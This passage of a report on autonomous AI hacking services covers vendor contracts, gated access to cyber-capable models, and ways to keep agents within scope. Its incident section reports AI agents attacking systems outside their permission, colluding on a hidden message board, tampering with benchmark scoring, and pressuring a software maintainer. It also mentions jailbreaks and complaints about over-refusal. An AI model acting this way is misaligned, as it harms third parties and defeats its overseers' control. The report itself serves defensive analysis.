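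| Customer's indemnity to the vendor | Claims about its use of the service | Claims related to testing its own systems, or to its gross negligence or unauthorized use | Losses related to targets that it submits or the software tests | Claims based on its data or on unauthorized use |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 12 months' payments for the service involved | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities, gross negligence, fraud and willful misconduct | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
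| Data and credentials | Customer keeps test passwords in AWS's password vault or supplies them through its own code | Vendor may publish usage data that doesn't identify the customer | Vendor may not train AI models on customer data | Customer must not put sensitive data into the service |
| Damage | Service comes "as is"; no liability for indirect loss | No liability for interruption or loss of data, with the same exceptions as the cap | No liability for damage to data or information systems | No liability for lost data or indirect loss |

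Some vendors require a stronger promise of authority than others. Rapid7's terms, as posted in March 2025, required customers to warrant that they had authorization from the owner of every system they tested. Horizon3.ai's wording is less clear, and a company that rents its shop software could sign it in good faith without asking who owns the server. AWS puts the duty in its guidance rather than its customer agreement, but the service terms that AWS (2026) updated on May 11 require customers to follow the technical documentation. AWS also makes customers prove technically that they control the target address.

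All four vendors promise to defend the customer against claims that the product infringes intellectual property, but none promises to do so if the agent attacks the wrong company. Customers are also responsible for misuse of their accounts. AWS holds them responsible for all activity under the account, including a thief's, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. XBOW holds them responsible for any use through their login credentials, with or without their knowledge.

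Because the caps follow the fees, customers have the least protection when they buy the cheapest tests, even though these can do as much damage as expensive ones. In November 2025, XBOW launched a single on-demand test priced from $6,000, so a first-time buyer could recover about that much. After a four-hour AWS test costing $1,200, the cap could be that same amount. A company that has used only AWS's free task-hours has paid nothing, so its cap would apparently be zero, except where the law forbids such a limit.

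The data clauses fit ordinary online software better than a hacking service. XBOW's definition of sensitive data includes payment card details and health records, which a successful attack may well retrieve. The customer promises not to submit such data, but it is unclear whether that promise covers data the agent takes from the customer's own database. Pentera's definition of customer data is better suited because it expressly includes data in the customer's applications.

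Horizon3.ai, Pentera and XBOW all promise to return or destroy confidential information when the contract ends, but their agreements don't say within how many days. If the subscription keeps renewing, a stolen password or a proven attack path could stay in the vendor's files for years. The lamp company should ask the vendor to delete stolen passwords soon after each test. AWS's advice to create new test logins with limited permissions makes sense with any vendor.

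Buyers have little contractual backing for a claim that an agent's attacks will break nothing. Horizon3.ai says that its attacks on live networks break nothing, but it excludes most liability for interruptions. Pentera's *Core Plus* terms, which cover software that customers install themselves, explicitly exclude liability for business interruption. AWS warns that its agent may have unexpected effects on an application and recommends testing only before release. Vendors of ordinary software use similar exclusions, so these clauses don't prove that the agents are dangerous.

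A buyer who wants to compare two agents should also check whether either contract forbids it. Horizon3.ai forbids customers to benchmark its service against competing products. AWS permits benchmarks if the customer discloses enough information for others to repeat them.

### The cloud host's conditions

The customer's contract with its cloud host also limits the test. The standing permission on AWS's *Penetration Testing* page covers only certain services. In the March 2022 version of the policy, these included virtual servers and load balancers, but AWS prohibited any assessment of its own infrastructure or of the cloud services themselves. Three years earlier, AWS had also made customers responsible for any damage their tests did to AWS or its other customers.

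Since 2017, Microsoft has let customers test their own Azure resources without prior approval, but it forbids denial-of-service attacks and tests of other customers' systems. Google Cloud doesn't require notice as long as the test affects only the customer's own projects. Neither policy gives a customer permission to attack a supplier that uses the same cloud. Horizon3.ai makes its customer responsible for ensuring that an external test complies with all third-party terms, including the cloud host's.

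Complaints about a test reach the customer too. Under the 2022 policy, AWS forwarded abuse reports to the customer and asked for the root cause and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. Someone who ran a test by hand can remember what happened, but a customer of an autonomous service has to check the agent's log. The customer's contract with the vendor should therefore guarantee quick access to a complete log.

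### A $2 million outage outside the scope

Suppose the lamp company pays a vendor $100,000 a year. The agent follows a link from the shop to a warehouse company's stock system, which is outside the scope, and overloads it. The outage costs the warehouse company $2 million.

The warehouse company never signed the vendor's contract, so the $100,000 cap doesn't limit what it can claim. It can sue the lamp company, the vendor or both. It may lose, because American and English courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and nobody physically damaged its machines. Its contract with the lamp company might give it a better claim or limit the one it has. If every claim fails, the warehouse company bears the whole $2 million loss.

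The warranty makes little difference here. Under Horizon3.ai's terms, the lamp company warranted its authority over the assets it had defined. The warehouse's system wasn't one of them, so the company didn't breach the warranty. If its engineer had listed the system by mistake, the vendor could claim for breach, but the terms cap both sides' liability. Without gross negligence or an indemnity, the vendor would recover at most $100,000.

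The indemnity matters much more. If the warehouse company wins $2 million from the vendor, the vendor will try to pass the bill to its customer:

- AWS has the strongest claim, because its indemnity covers any outside claim about the customer's use of the service and the cap doesn't apply to it.
- Pentera would have to argue that the warehouse's system was a "target", although it defines targets as systems that the customer submitted or approved. With Pentera Apps, it could also rely on the customer's liability for additional systems.
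- Horizon3.ai would have to argue that the claim relates to the testing of the *customer's* systems, because the agent was testing the shop when it strayed.
- XBOW would probably fail if the lamp company had used the service as agreed, and would then have to pay the $2 million itself.

If the warehouse company wins against the lamp company instead, the lamp company can try to recover the money from the vendor, but it would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract, for instance by ignoring an excluded address. Even then, the cap would leave the lamp company to pay $1.9 million, and the exclusion of indirect loss could prevent it from recovering the other $100,000. Horizon3.ai's cap does not apply in cases of gross negligence, which might include Horizon3.ai continuing to run tests when it knew its scope filter was broken.

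The table shows who pays before insurance and legal costs.

| What happens in court | Vendor pays | Lamp company pays | Warehouse company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse company's claims all fail | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| It wins against the lamp company, which recovers the full cap from the vendor | $100,000 | $1.9 million | $0 |
| It wins against the vendor, and the indemnity applies | $0 | $2 million | $0 |
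| It wins against the vendor, and the indemnity doesn't apply | $2 million | $0 | $0 |

Insurance may reduce these amounts, but only if the policy covers this kind of accident. The lamp company's general liability policy mainly covers injury and physical damage. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from such policies using standard wording from Verisk, which writes many of the industry's forms. A cyber policy mainly covers attacks on the policyholder's own systems, but in this case the attack came from the policyholder's own test.

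The vendor's professional liability policy, which covers claims that its service failed, is a better fit. Insurers have both restricted and expanded cover for AI. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for professional liability and some other policies. The same year, Armilla began selling insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that don't perform as expected. The Cloud Security Alliance advises buyers to check that both the master agreement and the insurance explicitly cover the AI's autonomous actions.

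Suppose the lamp company has a policy that does cover the accident, up to $1 million. If the warehouse company sues it directly and the vendor pays the full cap, the lamp company's share falls from $1.9 million to $900,000. If the lamp company instead owes the money under the indemnity, the insurer may refuse to pay anything, because many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder took on only by contract. The lamp company would then owe the full $2 million. Before accepting a vendor's terms, a customer should show the indemnity clause to its insurer and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers it.

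Under these terms, the lamp company is the party most likely to pay if the warehouse company wins. But it may not have $2 million. If it goes bankrupt, the loss falls on either the vendor, which was counting on the indemnity, or the warehouse company.

### Whether a warranty verifies anything

When the customer is a criminal, a warranty of authority shifts liability for losses but verifies nothing. Someone who orders a test under an invented company name will sign any warranty, and the vendor will find nobody to sue afterward. A warranty also does nothing to stop an agent from moving from an approved shop to an unapproved warehouse.

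The argument goes too far when applied to honest companies. A manager who has to sign a promise backed by an unlimited indemnity has a good reason to ask who owns the server, and may discover that the hosting firm does. A signed warranty is also evidence that the vendor honestly believed the customer had authority. Both benefits are small when an engineer ticks a box without reading the terms.

The indemnities also give the vendor less financial reason to make the agent's scope limits reliable, because the vendor can pass the cost of a stray attack to the customer. The vendor still has its reputation to protect, but it would make more sense for each party to bear the risks it controls. The customer chooses the targets, so it would pay if it listed a system it had no right to test. The vendor builds the software that is supposed to keep the agent on those targets, so it would pay, under a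 much higher cap, if the agent attacked a system the customer had excluded. A vendor that trusts its own scope limits should expect to pay little under that second term.

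## Deciding who gets access

A warranty doesn't stop a criminal, so someone has to check buyers before an agent attacks anything. The model maker can do this by deciding whose hacking requests its model will answer, and the platform vendor can do it by deciding who may start a test and against which target. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed access rules, while platform vendors publish much less about theirs.

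### OpenAI's Daybreak program

Model makers limit hacking mainly by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI relaxes these safeguards for users it has approved through a program called Daybreak, also known as Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how access levels change its models' responses to two requests. A user first asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refuses by default, but with trusted access it writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server. The user then asks for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive, builds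 the attack and tries it on a test server. The request included the website's address but no evidence that the user was allowed to attack it, so OpenAI was relying on its earlier approval of the user.

Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026. The table shows what each tier gave access to in late 2026, according to OpenAI. Red teaming, which appears in the table, means imitating a real attacker to see how well an organization copes.

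| Access | What it unlocks | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing beyond the general models with full safeguards | Secure code review, patching | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organizations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on those models and on newer ones such as Astra; use of GPT-5.6 Cyber | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations |
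| Red with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber as well | Same as Red | Organizations already in Red |

A security team with Blue access has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and fewer refusals, because Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have their standard safeguards at that level. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue users the version of Astra with relaxed safeguards.

The difference between the tiers is very large for offensive work. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits:

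| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the outer screening of requests, yet it raised the completion rate on this test by only half a percentage point, to 2.0%. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from the model's own training, and OpenAI trained a different model to get rid of them. OpenAI chose test requests that Blue isn't meant for, so the 98% refusal rate doesn't apply to Blue users' ordinary work.

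The test also measures willingness rather than skill. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which agents turn flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine into full exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6 Cyber within the standard 300-turn limit.

To join Daybreak, individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. Organizations go through a separate review, and a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organization using the programming interface must also send its requests from approved internet addresses, so stolen credentials won't work from other addresses. The relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects.

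OpenAI added more monitoring with GPT-6 Cyber, which checks in with the company more often when a user requests something high-risk, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). This monitoring matters most when an approved employee turns dishonest, because he already has the key, the right network and a verified name.

### Anthropic's three tiers

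Anthropic reorganized its own program in October 2026 and now offers three levels of access to its Claude models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target time for deciding most applications, though Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | User limit | Decision target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | None by default | Two days |
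| Red Team | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as accreditation by the industry body CREST or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two testers with recognized certificates. It must also supply a client reference or a redacted report or work order from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must document the company's security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

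Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at the source, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. A criminal with a newly invented company would fail these checks, but one who bought an old security testing firm with two certified employees might pass. Even an honest firm's credentials don't show whether it has permission to attack a particular target on a particular day, so Anthropic depends largely on the firm's word for that.

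Both companies have also made stolen credentials harder to use. Anthropic requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days and will stop accepting them at that tier on December 15, 2026. In its developer console, the two higher tiers already work only with API keys turned off. These restrictions should reduce the supply of stolen keys that unlock hacking abilities, which would be worth far more to criminals than the ordinary keys they trade now.

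### Uses that approval can unlock

Before deciding whom to approve, a model maker has to decide which abilities approval should unlock. Anthropic published its reasoning with Claude Fable 5, a model open to all users, whose classifiers sort requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. They include ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, and sending stolen data to an attacker's machine.
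- High-risk dual uses are what penetration testers do every day, such as breaking in, writing exploits and moving from one machine to the next.
- Low-risk dual uses lean toward defense, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, fixing known flaws and studying malware that somebody else wrote.

Anthropic blocks both of the riskier groups for Fable 5. It says it is waiting for better ways to limit high-risk dual uses to "known good actors". The verification program, which covers the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, looks like one such way. Changing the order number in the lamp shop's address is a high-risk dual use whoever does it, but the model responds differently to an approved user, even if the request is word for word the same.

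The boundary between prohibited and dual use is also different for approved users. Anthropic's list of activities prohibited at every tier includes mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage. It doesn't mention hiding from antivirus software, which is on Fable 5's prohibited list. Anthropic presents the first list as examples, so some requests outside it may still be refused. But Red Team Access covers imitating real adversaries, who do hide from antivirus software, so a realistic test of a company's defenses would be hard to run under Fable 5's rules.

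No classifier can perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic therefore blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

Some users get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting that makes the model answer anyway. The Russian-speaking seller Trim did this with Claude. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much they add to what an attacker could already do, the range of attacks they unlock, the effort needed to use them, and how easily others could find them.

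### Checks on the buyer and the target

The platform vendor has the customer's account details and the target the customer entered, which the model maker usually lacks. The vendor can therefore check whether the customer is who they claim to be and whether they control the target.

A vendor can't confirm a customer's identity from a business register alone, because a criminal can give the name of a real company. The vendor can also phone the company, using a number from the register or another independent source instead of the order form, and ask whether it ordered the test. The call would expose a stranger posing as one of the company's engineers, and might also expose a real engineer who ordered the test without her boss's approval. A payment card is weaker evidence, since criminals can buy stolen ones.

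Technical checks on the target usually rely on a code that the vendor generates for that order.

| Check | What the buyer does | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain record | Adds the code to the domain's public settings | Control of the domain name | Whose server the name points to |
| Uploaded file | Puts a file with the code on the website | Ability to publish files at that address | Who owns the server and the software |
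| Linked cloud account | Gives the vendor limited rights in the account | Administrator rights in that account | Whether its systems belong to the buyer or to a client |
| Installed agent | Runs the vendor's software on a machine in the network | Ability to run software on that machine | Authority over every other machine |

Anyone can register a domain and point it at a rival's server, so a vendor that checks only the domain record could send its agent to attack the rival. Requiring the buyer to upload a file containing a code to the server makes this harder, because the code would be missing from the rival's server. But a dishonest buyer could pass the check on their own server and redirect the domain before the test begins. The vendor should repeat the check when the test starts and stop if the domain later points somewhere else.

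Tests inside a network need a different method of checking ownership. Companies reuse the same ranges of internal addresses, so no public register shows who owns the machine at one of them. The vendor's software has to run inside the network, which keeps out a stranger on the internet but not someone who is already there. An attacker who has taken over one office computer could, in principle, order a test from it and receive a map of the rest of the network.

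Vendors differ in how much they check. AWS requires technical proof of control, while Pentera accepts a customer's promise alone for Pentera Apps. In its main product, Pentera asks customers to confirm each system the software finds, which catches honest mistakes but doesn't stop a wrongdoer from confirming systems he has no right to test.

None of the seven services compared earlier appears to publish identity requirements as detailed as Anthropic's. Some vendors may vet buyers carefully during a sales call, particularly for a large contract, but outsiders can't tell. Calling the buyer and asking who hosts the shop might take half an hour. That is little time to spend on an annual subscription, but it is awkward for a $1,200 test that a customer expects to start immediately. A vendor could limit the work by checking thoroughly at the first order and again only when the customer adds a target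 with a different owner.

### From model maker to vendor to customer

Approval under Daybreak doesn't automatically extend to a vendor's customers. OpenAI forbids members from reselling access, building it into a customer-facing product or letting outsiders use it. A company that wants to serve customers has to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. CyberScoop reported that the program began its August expansion with 16 major security vendors.

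OpenAI offers partners two arrangements. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into a tool with restricted workflows and selected outputs. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result. According to OpenAI's announcement, as reprinted by Pipeline, the work can include penetration testing and red teaming. ITPro reported that when the program covered GPT-5.5, the partner, not the customer, had direct access to the model.

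Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that a member offers to outsiders. For a managed service, the member's own staff must run the model and review what the customer receives. The customer never sends the model a prompt or sees its raw output. Anthropic has also begun accepting products whose customers can't direct the model, but only for Defense Access. Members can't yet apply for approval of products that let customers prompt the model.

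These rules poorly suit companies that sell autonomous hacking agents, because penetration testing falls under Red Team Access and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products at that level. A vendor could have its staff run every test and review every report, but that would bring back much of the cost that automation removes. Otherwise it would have to use Claude with the ordinary safeguards, or rely on a separate agreement or an older one, since Anthropic let earlier members keep their access on the same terms when it introduced the tiers. Wiz's Red Agent uses Claude Opus, presumably under one of these arrangements.

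A rival of the lamp company could order a test of shop.example from an approved vendor that doesn't check whether customers own their targets. The model maker would see a trusted vendor sending attack commands to an online shop, which is what it approved the vendor to do. The vendor would see a paying customer with a real name. Neither would know that the customer doesn't own the shop. If the model maker became suspicious, suspending the vendor's account would also interrupt tests for every other customer.

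A vendor could reduce this problem by attaching a permanent customer number to each request it sends to the model maker. If customer 4071 attacked 30 unrelated shops in a week, the model maker could notice and ask the vendor to investigate, without learning the customer's name. This works less well with XBOW's mix of models, because each model maker would see part of the attack and only XBOW could see all of it.

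Some routes let the model maker see more than others. A customer that uses Claude through certain other companies' applications can link its account there to Anthropic and apply for Defense or Red Team Access itself, so Anthropic knows which organization is behind the requests. For now, Anthropic limits its program on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts many companies' models, to organizations with an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review automated warnings.

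### The dispute over gated access

Security staff complain that the safeguards block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Approval reduces the problem but doesn't end it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only approved users could access, still failed to complete 43% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Anthropic also warns its own members to expect some mistaken blocks.

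Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*) that Daybreak Blue fixes the gap that left Hugging Face's staff unable to use leading models during the July break-in. But it does so only for organizations that have already applied. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for paperwork, but an intruder can do a great deal in that time. Companies that might need these models in an emergency should get approval in advance.

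Independent researchers have a stronger complaint. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as open to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, apart from a few existing exceptions. Anthropic likewise limits individuals to Defense Access. A skilled person who works alone would fail Anthropic's test for small firms, which requires two certified testers. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that companies with large budgets gain protection, while the maintainers of the open-source software they depend on face automated discovery tools without it.

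OpenAI has answered part of this objection with funding. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, describes $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months. Priorities include open-source projects, water systems, local governments and community banks. ITPro reported that more than 30 open-source projects, including cURL and Python, had also agreed to join OpenAI's effort with Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws. These programs help maintainers who lack money or staff, but they don't help a lone researcher whose work needs Red access, because that access is limited to organizations.

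Critics also object to private companies deciding who may defend themselves with the best tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. When it reviews an organization, it considers the legal environment, the risk that a government could compel access, and whether the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. It decides on Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign power company's access may depend on how the US government views it. Both model makers also have commercial interests in the market they are gatekeeping, since OpenAI sells its own security product and Anthropic has its indirect stake in RunSybil.

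A dispute over data showed that some users have little trust in this arrangement. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the data would be used only to prevent abuse.

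The companies' best defense for deciding who gets access is that somebody has to, and no public body currently does. A model maker can see misuse on its own service and act within minutes. But the companies could be more open about their decisions. Neither program's help page gives the number of applicants refused, members expelled or cases of abuse detected. With those figures, outsiders could begin to judge whether the checks catch criminals or mainly delay honest people.

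Many attackers never face these checks because they build their own agents on models that anyone can use. Those models are good enough for attacks on default passwords and old published flaws, so refusing access to GPT-6 Cyber prevents very few such attacks.

Access controls have more effect on rarer abilities, such as finding serious unknown flaws, as long as open-weight models lack them. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used logging software, would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Withholding a hacking ability similarly stops being useful once anyone can download a model that has it.

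O'Shei agrees that a head start is welcome but notes that software still has to withstand whatever comes after it. A head start helps most where fixes reach users quickly, as with Firefox, because most browsers install them automatically.

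## Keeping an agent inside its authorized targets

A vendor can confirm that the lamp company controls shop.example and still lose control of where the agent goes next. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute acted on systems they had no permission to touch. All of these cases involved evaluations or internal use, and none involved a commercial hacking service.

### Departures from scope in 2026

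The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to turn one known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was testing its own models on it in July when agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated without charging a fee but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13.

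The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents also used the board to organize joint projects to fool or tamper with the software that scored the benchmark. Some joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk, which helped the group get further than any agent could have alone.

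OpenAI had told the models not to break into other companies' servers, so vague instructions don't explain the break-in. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a newsletter post by abstatisticalconsulting, quotes part of ExploitGym's standard prompt, which also rules out exploits that rely on an unrelated flaw. OpenAI may have changed that prompt for its own runs. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

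The UK institute's July test had a gap in its instructions. The agents had to break into three connected practice networks, and the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. The institute also gave them live internet access to download tools, but it didn't explain what else they could use it for. OpenAI reports that the institute considers this gap a possible contributing cause. To measure the models' full ability, the institute had also turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests.

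OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of the 19 events. In one, it opened accounts with outside companies and used a credential that another lab's agent had left in public view. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup didn't work and no outside system appears to have contacted the server.

Another lab's models caused the other 17. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often answered that such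 an attack would be harmful.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes other cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

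### What carries over to a paid test

How often these agents strayed is a poor guide to how often a commercial service's agents would. The UK institute had deliberately removed safeguards, and OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a benchmark. A vendor also builds its harness for customers' systems, with scope limits that a laboratory may not have thought necessary inside a sealed environment.

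In the Hugging Face and UK cases, the agents strayed while working on the task they had been given. A commercial agent can stray in the same way when the lamp shop resists every attack and a neighboring server looks weak. The vendor can't count on the model's usual refusals to prevent this, because model makers relax them for approved penetration testers.

A fourth incident is closer to the kind of mistake an ordinary customer might make. In July, the security lab Irregular ran hacking puzzles on OpenAI models and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one puzzle shared its name with a real domain, so a model attacked the real website through a basic flaw and used login details it found there. OpenAI reports that Irregular paused the evaluations and that the affected parties were told.

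That model seems not to have detected that it had left the puzzle, so training it to respect boundaries would not have helped. The lamp company's engineer could cause the same accident by mistyping her shop's address, unless the vendor's ownership check caught the error.

### How often a model attacks something off-limits

OpenAI based its ExploitGym Honeypot test on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gives the model a hard task and places weakly protected support services within its reach. If the model attacks any of these services, it has left the scope. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports the share of graded runs that left the scope. The table shows the share that stayed within it.

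| Model | Deployment safety instructions | Runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No | 94.49% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 99.93% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | 100% |

Without the instructions, the newer model strayed about one-eightieth as often as its predecessor. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious about what the user intends and less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the trainers didn't want. This training fits the failure in July, when agents attacked the scoring software.

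A hacking service runs its agent many times, though. If each run has a 99.93% chance of staying in scope and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs leaves scope is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%.

| Independent runs | At least one departure, GPT-5.6 Cyber | At least one departure, GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 50% |

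The XBOW customer that tested 180 applications in a month would have a 12% chance of at least one departure at GPT-6 Cyber's rate, assuming one run per application. Horizon3.ai's 300,000 tests would produce about 210 departures. Neither company's agent has a published rate, so these figures only illustrate how a small rate adds up over many runs.

Real runs aren't independent. Suppose a vendor's 1,000 runs fall into 100 groups of ten, and the runs in each group always behave alike because they face the same network with the same tempting neighboring system. The average number of departures is still 0.7, but the chance of any departure falls from 50% to about 7%, and when one happens, all ten runs in the group stray together. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often departures occur and understates how many occur at once. At Hugging Face, where agents could influence one another,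 hundreds joined the same attack.

The honeypot's forbidden services are also unusually easy to attack, so the model may be less likely to attack off-limits services on a customer's ordinary network. But the limits may be harder to identify there. OpenAI decided beforehand which honeypot services were off-limits, while an agent at the lamp shop may have to work out for itself that a checkout page with the shop's name in its address runs on another company's server.

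A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists test awareness as one limit of its alignment evaluations for Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on. The card also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

That warning applies to the 100% figure, because how much it shows depends on the number of runs. Riley doesn't give that number, but the 99.93% figure allows a rough estimate. It must come from at least 1,334 runs, because a single failure in fewer runs would round to more than 0.07%. If OpenAI also did 1,334 runs with the deployment instructions, and the instructions made no difference, there would still be a 39% chance of seeing no failures.

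A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,334 runs that is 0.22%, three times the 0.07% measured without the instructions. OpenAI would need about 4,300 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 0.07%. It may have done that many. If not, the 100% result is encouraging but weak evidence that the instructions improved anything.

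### Permission that a program can check

The customer's scope usually reaches the model as text in a prompt, which the model may not follow. Dos Santos argues that the harness should enforce the scope instead. If the limits exist only in the prompt, an agent that follows a link to someone else's server may break the law, and its operator learns of it afterwards from the agent's report.

His design starts with a signed authorization, a small file that the harness checks before each action. It contains:

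- the client that issued it and the operator running the test
- the engagement and the particular copy of the harness that may use the file
- the permitted targets, as host names, ranges of network addresses or parts of a website
- the most serious kind of action allowed, and the environment it applies to
- a start time, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number that is valid only once

A digital signature protects the contents. It is a code calculated from the file with a secret key, so changing even one character makes the signature invalid. The harness then admits an action only under this rule:

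**admit (t, a) only if verify(A, σ, K) ∧ nbf ≤ now ≤ exp ∧ fresh(nonce) ∧ aud(A) = self ∧ (t, a) ⊑ A ∧ (t, a) ⊑ cfg**

Here *t* is the target, *a* the action, *A* the authorization, σ its signature and *K* the key that checks the signature. The authorization starts at *nbf* ("not before") and ends at *exp*, *aud* is the copy of the harness allowed to use it, and *cfg* is the harness's own settings. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊑ means "is within".

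Suppose the lamp company authorizes a test of shop.example from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. and allows the agent to read data but not change it. At 11 p.m., the agent proposes to open order 10482, which belongs to the second test shopper. A minute later, it proposes to send attack text to Stripe's payment server.

| Condition | Meaning | Open the test order | Attack Stripe's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify(A, σ, K) | The signature is valid | Yes | Yes |
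| nbf ≤ now ≤ exp | The permission is in force | Yes | Yes |
| fresh(nonce) | Nobody is reusing an old permission | Yes | Yes |
| aud(A) = self | This copy of the harness may use it | Yes | Yes |
| (t, a) ⊑ A | The authorization covers this action on this target | Yes | No |
| (t, a) ⊑ cfg | The local settings also allow it | Yes | No |
| Result | | Admit | Refuse |

A single "no" is enough for a refusal. The rule doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so an agent that has convinced itself that Stripe's server belongs to the lamp shop gets the same answer as one that knows it doesn't.

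The local settings can narrow the authorization but can't widen it. The lamp company's engineer can exclude /admin/delete in the settings without asking anyone to sign a new file, but she can't add a warehouse company's server that way. The expiry time also keeps an overnight test from continuing when shoppers return. From 6 a.m., every new action fails the second condition, even if the agent is halfway through an attack.

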